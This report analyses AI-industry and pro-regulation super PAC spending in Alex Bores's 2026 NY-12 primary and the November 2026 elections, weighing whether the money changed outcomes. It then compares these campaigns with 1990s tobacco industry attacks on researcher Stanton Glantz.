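In September 2025, Representative Jerry Nadler announced that he would retire after more than 20 years in Congress. His district, New York's 12th, covers the middle of Manhattan and is among the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country. Bores soon joined the race to succeed him. His rivals included Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the Upper West Side and former Nadler aide; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; and George Conway, a lawyer known for criticising Trump.

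On 17 November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Its leaders said he had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to a CNBC report in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores wrote in an opinion article the following June that the group first promised to spend "millions" and raised the figure to at least $10 million three weeks later (*Alex Bores*, 2026).

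Bores stood to gain from the attention because he was one of about eight candidates, and two of the others were already famous. Common Dreams reported that he told reporters that if the industry feared "people who understand their business regulating their business", it was "telling on themselves". He said he simply forwarded the group's statements to his constituents, and he later thanked the group for its "partnership" in raising the issue.

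### The advertisements

Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, ran its first advertisement in December, while Hochul was negotiating the RAISE Act. It attacked the bill as a threat to innovation and jobs. It also mentioned a fundraiser Bores co-hosted for Hochul, which supporters of effective altruism had attended. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and some of its members believe advanced AI could destroy humanity. The advertisement then showed Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted cryptocurrency executive who had funded the movement, in an orange jumpsuit.

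Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, said the group wanted to portray Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem. Donors affiliated with AI safety groups did give Bores's campaign about $420,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and employees of major AI developers gave another $364,000.

The second advertisement, in January, was about Bores's work at Palantir. He was employed there from 2014 to 2019, and helped lead its partnerships with the federal government for almost a year and a half. The advertisement said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. ICE raids were in the news every day at the time, and federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis. For Democratic voters in Manhattan, this was a much more damaging charge than that he had sponsored an AI bill.

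Bores sent Think Big a letter demanding that it stop running the advertisement, but Think Big kept running it. Bores said he had never worked on Palantir's contract with ICE and had left the company because of it. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) confirmed that his time at Palantir overlapped with the contract, which doesn't show that he worked on it. The article also noted that the controversy over the contract began well before he left.

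Leading the Future was attacking Bores for working at Palantir, which Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's backers, had co-founded. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. In February, the network released another attack about Palantir, saying that the company's employees were donating to Bores.

City & State reported that Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on the first advertisement, which carried a policy message, and $326,000 on the second, which carried an unrelated one. Bores had expected the group to avoid AI because polls showed that voters wanted rules on it.

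### Money arrives on Bores's side

Leading the Future attacked Bores early and for several months spent much more than his allies. By 10 March, its network had spent $1.95 million against him, while Public First's network had spent $602,208 for him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. In its first advertisement in the race, Public First said "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat.

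By June, Bores's allies were spending more than his opponents. Newsday reported shortly before the vote that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him and that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" against candidates who supported regulation. OpenAI had not made the donations that funded the attacks on Bores, but Larsen's statement is good evidence that the attacks brought Bores money he would not otherwise have received.

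Rivals used this help against Bores. At debates, they said he was a pawn in a corporate fight, and Schlossberg told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Vlasto had made a similar accusation. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, rejected this and said his organisation had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's gift. Voters could not check his claim because Public First Action does not name its donors.

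### The result and the spending totals

Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026. By 11:50 that night, he had 40,106 votes (39 percent) to Bores's 35,822 (35 percent), according to *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026). Schlossberg had 10 percent, the public health expert Nina Schwalbe 7 percent and Conway 6 percent. The certified count may differ slightly. According to City & State (2026), super PAC money spent on the two leading candidates made the primary the most expensive in the city that year.

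| Who paid for the campaign | Aim | Approximate total | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Defeat Bores | $8 million | Mostly personal gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans |
| Public First's super PACs | Elect Bores | $13 million | Largely undisclosed donors |
| Other groups supporting Bores | Elect Bores | $6 million | Partly Larsen, who pledged $3.5 million |
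| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | Elect Lasher | $10 million | Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York |

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave the totals for Leading the Future, Public First and the Bloomberg-backed group. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported $19 million for all the AI safety groups that supported Bores, and subtracting Public First's $13 million leaves the $6 million. If Larsen paid his whole pledge, about $2.5 million of that came from other donors.

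Published totals for the race differ mostly because writers counted different groups. Sledge counted only the two main networks and found $21.3 million in federal records. Rogelberg's $27 million also includes the other groups that backed Bores, and adding Bloomberg's money brings the total to about $37 million. None of these totals includes spending by the candidates' own campaigns.

After his defeat, Bores said "oligarchs" had spent over $10 million on the race. Leading the Future had pledged that much, but its reported spending against him was about $8 million. Rogelberg, writing in Fortune, wrongly attributed the $27 million to two AI companies. Individual executives and investors paid for most of the campaign against Bores, and Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the company's gifts on elections.

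### Did industry money defeat Bores?

NOTUS described the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The group had promised to defeat Bores, and he lost narrowly. Lasher led by 4,284 votes, so Bores would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's votes, roughly 2 percent of all votes cast, had gone to him instead. An $8 million campaign in one district could plausibly have changed that many votes, especially with an accusation as serious as the one about ICE.

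But Bloomberg's $10 million could also have decided such a close race, as could Lasher's endorsements from Bloomberg, Hochul and Nadler, who had held the seat for decades. Rogelberg reported that Lasher was expected to win. Bores's supporters also outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, which further complicates the claim. If Bloomberg's money is counted with the attacks, outside spending was almost even, with about $18 million against Bores and $19 million for him. However, Leading the Future had months to shape voters' views of Bores before most of the spending in his favor began.

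Polls do not settle the matter, because the published ones came from groups with a stake in the race. Transformer reported three of them in March:

| | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll for Public First Action | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Poll for Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Poll for Conway's campaign | 11% | Not reported | 25% | Not reported |
| Election night | 35% | 39% | 10% | 6% |

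Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a pro-regulation advocacy group, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Bores gained a great deal of support after the attacks began, but Lasher gained even more in Leading the Future's poll without being attacked by an AI group. Many voters were undecided in March, and they may have moved to the two leading candidates as the others faded.

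The attacks could have helped Bores by making him better known and bringing him donations, but they could also have persuaded some voters that he had worked for ICE. Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google, Facebook and Twitter, thought the attention lifted Bores above the other candidates but would be a net negative if he lost. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt his chances of winning.

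Given the small margin, Bores might well have won if Think Big had run no advertisements and he had still received $19 million of support. But if Leading the Future had never targeted him, he would probably have gone without much of that support and the national attention, and he might have finished further behind. The claim that industry money beat him is therefore plausible as a judgment of the advertisements alone, but much weaker as a judgment of the decision to target him.

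An unnamed person familiar with AI groups' spending predicted in March that Leading the Future could "defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory". Any one candidate in a field that large is likely to lose, so a group that wants a reputation for defeating its opponents can improve its record by targeting candidates in crowded races.

Leading the Future spent $8 million in the race, but its policy gain looks small because the winner it helped send toward Congress, Lasher, also supports AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. Before the vote, Carson called him "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future did keep out a candidate who knew the subject unusually well and had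 made it central to his campaign. That matters because a member who will write a bill and spend months negotiating over it is more valuable to its supporters than one who votes for it.

### Were other legislators deterred?

Adam Billen, Encode AI's vice president of public policy, argued that the main goal of the campaign against Bores was "to scare other legislators into submission" rather than to defeat him. He thought politicians learned from the first advertisement that regulating AI would make them a target, and from the second how bad that could be.

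Some of the group's conduct fits this view. It announced its target seven months before the vote, although secrecy would have given Bores less time to raise money. It also kept attacking him after it had accepted the final RAISE Act. When it released its first advertisement against Bores, it also released one praising Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, and spent more than $700,000 on it. Vlasto said the group wanted to show the contrast with Bores. Other politicians could see from the two advertisements how the group might treat them if they opposed or supported the industry.

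Leading the Future also had a simpler reason to oppose Bores than frightening others. It wants Congress to override state laws, and he would have fought that in the House. Bores wrote that the group's founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him, but he was a candidate using their opposition to raise money, and Vlasto's own statements were about winning the race and discrediting Bores's position.

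Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative in Vermont, belongs to the same informal group of about 20 state legislators working on technology as Bores. She told Politico Magazine in March that several members were watching his race. "It's terrifying," she said. "We're all pretty nervous." Yet she was running for the state Senate at the time, and she said the pressure had made members more willing to help one another. Her account shows that the campaign frightened legislators who might sponsor similar bills, but not that any of them dropped one.

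Bores made a stronger claim in June, writing that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. He named nobody and gave no evidence. Even if the claim is true, the leaders may have had other reasons, such as AI's low priority among voters. Rogelberg cited a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues by importance to voters.

By contrast, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, won election to the state Senate on the same day as the New York primary after openly criticising AI super PACs, according to Axios. He said he would continue to work on AI in the Senate. Earlier in the year, the White House, held by his own party, had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, but Axios did not report any advertising campaign against him comparable to the one against Bores. His victory shows that a legislator could defy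 the industry and win, though it gives little indication of how he would have done against $8 million in opposing spending.

Lasher's experience may matter more to legislators deciding how far to go. He co-sponsored Bores's bill, but Leading the Future spent money only against Bores. A legislator could conclude that voting for an AI safety bill, or even co-sponsoring it, is much safer than leading the effort. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, which opposed the RAISE Act, similarly told Fortune that politicians who lead a push for regulation without the industry's input will become targets. But Bores had asked for the industry's input and accepted many of its changes. Other sponsors who notice this may decide that compromise offers little protection.

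Kovacevich also said that Public First was sending the opposite signal by promising to support such politicians. After New York, a possible sponsor knows that both sides can act on their promises, and that Bores lost even though he received more money than his opponents spent attacking him. Kovacevich doubted that the two sides would fight another battle like it. If they don't, the next sponsor can be less certain of both the threat and the offer of protection.

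Most state legislatures had finished their main work for the year by the time New York voted, so the 2027 sessions will be the first with a full set of bills that sponsors wrote knowing that Bores lost.

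## The November 2026 elections: which sponsors won and what the money achieved

Two sponsors of state AI laws won seats in Congress on 3 November 2026, just over four months after Bores lost his primary. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will represent San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator, took a House seat from a Republican. The pro-regulation network helped both men. Leading the Future, which had spent $8 million against Bores, does not seem to have campaigned against either.

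### Wiener and Rutinel

Wiener ran for the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi had held for nearly 40 years. In November he faced another Democrat, Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, because California's top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party. Pelosi endorsed Chan in May, and major labour groups and Senator Adam Schiff also supported her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*. The state and local Democratic parties endorsed Wiener. Chan conceded the day after the vote, though she expected the final margin to be much narrower.

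In October, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener. Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, took the figure from Punchbowl News and noted that it might exceed everything Chan's own campaign had raised. Anthropic's terms bar Public First Action from spending the company's gifts on elections, so the money should have come from other donors, whom the group does not name. The article still stressed Anthropic's backing of the group. In New York, Bores's rivals had used similar help for him to present him as one company's candidate. Chan's supporters could have done the same to Wiener, who won the seat whether or not they did.

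The money may not be why Wiener won either. He had written more than 100 laws and was already one of California's best-known legislators. His supporters mostly cited his effectiveness and his willingness to fight the Trump administration. He had also sought the support of wealthy technology leaders while writing his AI bills, and some of them backed his campaign.

Rutinel defeated Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th district. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. Colorado's 2024 AI law deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It is not AI safety legislation in the sense of SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, although the industry opposes it for some of the same reasons.

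Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans, and You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives both figures and lists no spending in the race by groups that favor light regulation. News reports on Wiener's race don't mention any either. As late as September, the New York primary accounted for nearly all of Leading the Future's spending against candidates. That makes a large campaign against Wiener or Rutinel unlikely, but only checking the filings for each race could rule out smaller sums or support for their opponents.

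The only one of these three sponsors who lost was the one Leading the Future attacked. Three such different races are not enough to show that the attack caused the loss. Wiener's and Rutinel's wins show other legislators that a sponsor can win higher office with the help of AI safety money, but not that a sponsor can win despite $8 million of hostile advertising.

Leading the Future may have had ordinary reasons to stay out of the race. Chan, a progressive with union support, offered the industry no obvious advantage over Wiener. By autumn the network was also dealing with backlash to its campaign against Bores.

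### The networks' records

Both networks claimed success after the election. NDTV Profit gave these figures:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41 (85 percent) | 10 (59 percent) |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that point, including the Mississippi Senate race, where it supported the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. Its final record could therefore be slightly better.

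The spending totals are uncertain. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News in *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It spent about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That leaves roughly $17 million of the $54 million unaccounted for, which could include state races, the network's nonprofit, overheads or money that its affiliates had received but not yet spent.

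By 14 October, the main committee had transferred $47 million to other committees in its network, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), a machine-translated article. Adding these transfers to the affiliates' advertising counts the same money twice. The gap between the claimed total and reported election spending is even larger for Public First.

Committees had to file their first post-election reports in early December. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) described some of them, including one that showed Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each giving $2.5 million to Trump's super PAC. It gave no new figures for either AI network, so the totals in the table remain estimates from the days after the vote.

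### Why a win rate misleads

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, but a group can achieve a record like that without changing any results. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance. It can expect about 43 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. NDTV Profit noted that many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and had little record on AI.

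Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that its spending was less effective, because a group that enters more uncertain races will lose more of them. Public First's total also presumably includes Bores's defeat in the New York primary, while Leading the Future gets no credit for opposing him because its total includes only candidates it supported.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) corrects for this by separating competitive races from those in which a group's candidate was a clear or likely favourite. White applied this method to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself. A Fairshake spokesman had claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White found that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it had spent supported losing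 candidates.

Fairshake did especially badly in competitive general elections, losing three of four. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat even though cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million to stop him, nearly five times what they spent on any other race. Brown's defeat in 2024 had been Fairshake's best-known success, and the network had taken credit almost immediately. Its only win among the four was in Nebraska, where it helped Senator Pete Ricketts keep his seat.

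The industry had better results in primaries. Its super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that, nearly two-thirds, supported winners. But they also spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in an Illinois House race and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida. All three Democrats won their primaries and then won in November.

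White thinks much of these groups' leverage in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them, and that this fear has now weakened. Her reasoning fits deterrence theory, but legislators might also conclude that Brown, an experienced former senator running in a strong year for his party, could survive attacks that would defeat them.

### Contested races with AI money

AI groups mostly avoided contested general elections. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to such races, according to Sledge, who combined federal filings with independent race ratings. But the two main networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, most of it in races whose outcome was in doubt. The New York contest alone accounted for more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million.

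Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October, and its network held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny. It could therefore have spent far more in contested races but chose not to.

White's first count, on the morning after the election, covered 12 competitive races. The side that cryptocurrency or AI groups supported had lost nine of them. These groups had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Most of the losing money was cryptocurrency money in Ohio, and the AI total mixed groups with opposite aims. Separating the networks gives a clearer picture:

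| Race | Who spent, and on what | Amount | Did the spender's side win the seat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group, for Darline Graham (R) | $4.1–4.8 million | No |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,428 | No |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $509,000 | No |
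| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout | $612,000 | Yes |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Yes |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | $960,000 | No |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | $263,000 | Yes |

Leading the Future also supported Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, who lost. In the races that White considered competitive, the network therefore had no wins and four losses, with Jay Feely's race in Arizona still undecided on 4 November. A broader definition of competitive would add Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who kept his seat. Miller and colleagues described his district as hotly contested, and the network had spent more than $300,000 on him in the primary. Including him makes the record one win in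 five decided races, which is much poorer than 41 in 48 but based on very few races.

Public First's candidates won two of the three contested races in the table. Several other Republicans it supported lost, while its Democratic candidates did better, according to UA.News. In North Carolina and Alabama, each network had already helped its preferred candidate through a primary. The money may have worked in the primaries, even though the nominee then lost to a Democrat.

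Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that draws on technology workers and unions, had the best record for its size. It spent more than $1 million against Flint and Gomez and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. A bad year for Republicans could by itself explain why Flint and Buckhout lost, but not why Gomez, a Democrat, did. His race is therefore better evidence that the group's opposition mattered, though it is only one race, and challengers sometimes beat incumbents for local reasons.

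### Darline Graham's defeat

In South Carolina, a safe Republican seat became an expensive loss. Trump carried the state by 18 points in 2024, and he chose Graham as the Republican candidate. She faced Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" and promised phone-free schools and stronger online protections for children.

When Graham's seat began to look vulnerable in the last weeks of the campaign, Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, started spending heavily to support him. Miller and colleagues put its total at $4.8 million. Stan and UA.News reported the same total but split it between Building the Future and American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate. White and NDTV Profit counted about $4.1 million. Andrews won and will be the first Democrat to represent South Carolina in the Senate in more than two decades.

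Brad Carson of Public First said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". He may be right, but Graham was already in trouble when most of the money arrived, which suggests a simpler explanation. A group that spends to rescue weak candidates will often lose even if its advertisements help them. If South Carolina had remained safely Republican, a small donation to Graham would have counted as another win.

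Some of this spending also came after the cut-off for Sledge's analysis. His 5 percent was about $3 million of roughly $60 million in direct spending. Even if all $4.8 million for Graham came after the cut-off, including it would raise the share to only about 12 percent.

### The national swing and opinion on AI

Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats, according to the Hindustan Times. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported. Donors with no particular interest in AI safety laws did just as badly. Elon Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees, mostly to help Republicans, but only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost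 all five of its most important races.

The swing explains much of the AI groups' record in contested races, because most of the candidates they supported there were Republicans. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, supported four Republicans who lost: Mike Rogers in Michigan, Susan Collins in Maine, Ashley Hinson in Iowa and Roger Marshall in Kansas. Public First's Republicans also had trouble, even though Public First favoured stricter rules. If voters had chosen mainly on AI policy, the two networks' Republicans should have fared differently from each other.

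In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters nevertheless said that AI would do society more harm than good. Many communities also voted on data centres, which house the computers used for AI. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, while NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict them. In Texas and Ohio, Democrats who won statewide races campaigned on unease about data centres.

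These results don't measure support for frontier-model rules. A voter can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its use of electricity and water, and have no opinion on safety testing. The exit poll recorded voters' opinions about AI, but not whether those opinions decided their votes. AI had ranked low in an earlier survey of voters' priorities.

Unpopularity can still affect legislators directly. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of angering voters on AI than of the industry's spending. If he is right, public opinion now weakens the deterrent effect of that spending. But Jacquez was describing regulation in general, and voters seldom notice the liability or audit clauses that lobbyists bargain over.

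### How much advertising can change

Political scientists have tested campaign persuasion with field experiments that contact a random group of voters and compare their choices with those of voters who weren't contacted. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in a general election was zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months before the vote, but the effect faded. The effects were clearer in primaries.

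Most of those experiments tested visits, telephone calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television and online advertising, where super PACs spend most of their money. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. The average effect on voting intentions was below one percentage point and was not noticeably larger during the primaries. But the candidates were national figures, and most people already had opinions about them. Voters can learn much more from an advertisement about a state legislator running for Congress for the first time.

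Leading the Future's strategy broadly follows this research. According to UA.News, the network concentrated on primaries because it thought money could do more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy. The campaign against Bores began about six months before a crowded primary, which is close to the best conditions for persuasion. Conditions were close to the worst for the spending for Graham, which came late in a Senate race where partisan loyalties and national anger at Republicans swayed most voters.

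The same research makes it hard to credit either network with November victories. A few hundred thousand dollars against Evans probably changed few votes in a year when dozens of Republican seats changed hands. Public First's $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee is more likely to have affected the result. Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman who helps lead House Democrats' work on AI, narrowly beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, in a March primary.

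### Donors who withdrew

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, which would have been his own money. He called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), published on 1 October. NDTV Profit linked the decision to protests by OpenAI employees after the Bores race.

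Two weeks later, Ron Conway, the investor who had opposed SB 1047, distanced himself from the network. He was its only named Democratic donor, according to NDTV Profit. His spokesperson said he would not give again, and he started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

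These withdrawals are some of the clearest evidence that the campaign against Bores had drawbacks for its funders beyond the money they spent. In the deterrence models, punishing a refusal takes only money. But Brockman also faced anger from employees whom a rival developer would gladly hire, and Conway had relationships with Democrats to protect. If legislators expect donors to withdraw after one campaign, they have less reason to fear another.

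The network finished the election with just over $20 million, according to Stan, and UA.News reported that it intends to spend again in 2028. Its other main donors could easily replace what it lost. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to the midterms, mostly to help Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. Only part of that went to Leading the Future.

### What the winners will do

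Support in an election does not commit a candidate to a policy. American Mission's network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. As governor he can sign or veto state bills, so backing him may do more harm to the network's goal of stopping state regulation than Graham's defeat.

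Other winners have taken positions that both sides could claim. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support from the network, came closer to its position by emphasising innovation and competitiveness in federal legislation. These statements do not show how either man would vote on a particular bill.

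Wiener and Rutinel have more experience with AI legislation than most members, but they will start with little seniority. In *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, Pho (2026) questioned how much influence a first-term member could have, even in a Democratic majority that seemed ready to regulate AI.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the election results by saying that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," and he urged anyone serious about regulation to build a broad coalition. Under Senate rules, 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats before the election, so a gain of nine would leave them four short of 60. NDTV Profit added that a determined opponent can stop or weaken a bill more easily than its supporters can pass it, because the bill must also pass the House and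 avoid a presidential veto. Even limited access to a few members can therefore be valuable.

But the network also wants Congress to pass a single federal framework that overrides state laws. That would need the same 60 votes, and the new Democratic majorities have little reason to accept a framework without strong safety rules. If neither side can pass a bill, California's SB 53 remains in force and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The blocking power that Hunt described would protect AI companies from stricter federal rules but leave them with the state laws that Leading the Future was founded to replace.

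## Tobacco companies against scientists, regulators and legislators

In the 1990s, American cigarette companies campaigned against a scientist, several federal agencies, a Senate bill and the congressman behind a law on sales to minors. Outsiders know more about these campaigns than about the AI industry's because many of the cigarette companies' internal files are now public. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) reports that someone leaked a few thousand of them to a tobacco researcher in 1994, and that the companies' 1998 settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states released millions more. The files include the kinds of plans, invoices and budgets that never appear in lobbying reports.

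Landman and Glantz (2009), in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research*, warn that tobacco companies tended to destroy documents and that other sources can seldom confirm the documents that survive. Glantz was also the target of the campaign the paper describes, and they acknowledge that this leaves the paper open to accusations of bias.

### The scientist: Stanton Glantz's research grant

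Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), drew the industry's attention in May 1990. He and a colleague, William Parmley, estimated that second-hand smoke caused about 53,000 deaths a year among American nonsmokers, 37,000 of them from heart disease. At first the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and public relations arm, objected in its own name, but after 1991 the companies mostly worked through other people. The journal *Circulation* published the estimate along with three critical letters. The industry had generated all three, and only one disclosed the connection.

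In 1994, the National Cancer Institute awarded Glantz $598,686 over three years to study how state and local advocacy affected tobacco policy. One of the project's five parts compared the industry's contributions to state legislators with what those legislators did on tobacco.

Philip Morris then drafted "Action Plan: Scientists", which named only one researcher, Glantz. The company considered running advertisements to embarrass scientists, writing to their deans and using "credible third parties" to carry its message. It also planned to approach allies on the congressional committees that control spending, so that health agencies would learn that "funding sloppy tobacco research is no longer 'cost-free'".

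Early in 1995, a member of the American Smokers Alliance, a group that Philip Morris had helped start, circulated a report calling the grant a waste of cancer money. In March, an offshoot of the alliance bought an advertisement in the Washington Times that readers could clip and send to their representatives. The advertisement described its sponsors as citizens who contributed $10 a month. The cigarette company RJ Reynolds hired a public relations firm to draft opinion articles against the grant, though Landman and Glantz could not establish whether any newspaper ran them.

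Landman and Glantz found records of these payments to people and organisations that criticised him:

| Who paid | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | The public television network behind *Technopolitics*, which gave a whole programme to the grant | $630,000, 1993–95 |
| RJ Reynolds | An economist, for work with a co-author on the book *CancerScam* | $150,000 billed in August 1995 |
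| Tobacco Institute | Joseph Wu, a biochemist who wrote letters against Glantz's work | $72,275 in 1995–96 |
| Philip Morris | American Smokers Alliance | At least $35,000, 1994–95 |
| National Smokers Alliance, a group created for Philip Morris | Michael Evans, an economic consultant | $10,000 in March 1997 |

Most of these sums bought other things too, so adding them up would not give the cost of the campaign against Glantz.

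The companies came closest to succeeding in Congress. In July 1995, the House Appropriations Committee wrote in a report that research on tobacco contributions to state legislators did "not properly fall within" the cancer institute's work. Only Glantz's grant fitted that description. John Porter, an Illinois Republican, chaired the subcommittee responsible for the institute's budget, and Kraft Foods, then owned by Philip Morris, had its headquarters in his district. The House passed the spending bill on 4 August. Philip Morris's Washington staff then asked in a memo who would be "the industry's horse in the Senate".

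Medical organisations and academics fought back. Twenty-nine prominent doctors and academics signed an advertisement in the New York Times, and the president of the American Cancer Society organised pressure on Porter in his own district. In April 1996, the cancer institute's director told the subcommittee that the institute had stopped funding the part of the project that studied contributions. It moved the money to the other parts, so the grant did not shrink. The American Cancer Society paid $74,000 for the dropped part, and Glantz continued it.

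A second attack concerned a 1994 study in which Glantz and Lisa Smith found that smoking bans did not significantly change restaurants' revenue. The National Smokers Alliance hired Evans to criticise the study and asked the *American Journal of Public Health* to reopen it. The journal's editor sent the critique to reviewers and rejected it in scathing terms. Glantz and Smith published small corrections that left their conclusions unchanged. In July 1997, a new group organised by the alliance's president sued the University of California, accusing Glantz of scientific misconduct. A court dismissed the suit in November, and two appeals failed, but university staff still had to spend a good deal of time on depositions and filings.

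Someone with no tobacco money could also have objected to the grant, because taxpayers fund a cancer institute to reduce cancer, and a study of legislators' votes looks more like political science. The institute's defenders answered that the Surgeon General had called for research on tobacco lobbying in 1989, and Donna Shalala, the health secretary, said the grant fell well within the institute's mandate. The documents do not settle that dispute, but they show that the companies and their contractors produced much of what looked like public anger and concealed their part in it.

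Landman and Glantz go too far when they pair each proposal in the Philip Morris plan with an event that seems to match it, because some of the events, such as the letters to *Circulation*, happened before the company wrote the plan. The evidence for the industry's role in Congress is stronger, because Philip Morris and Tobacco Institute staff described that effort in memos at the time. Landman and Glantz also suggest that such attacks could scare other scientists away from the subject, but they don't measure how many changed their plans, and Glantz himself kept working on it.

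### The agency: the EPA and second-hand smoke

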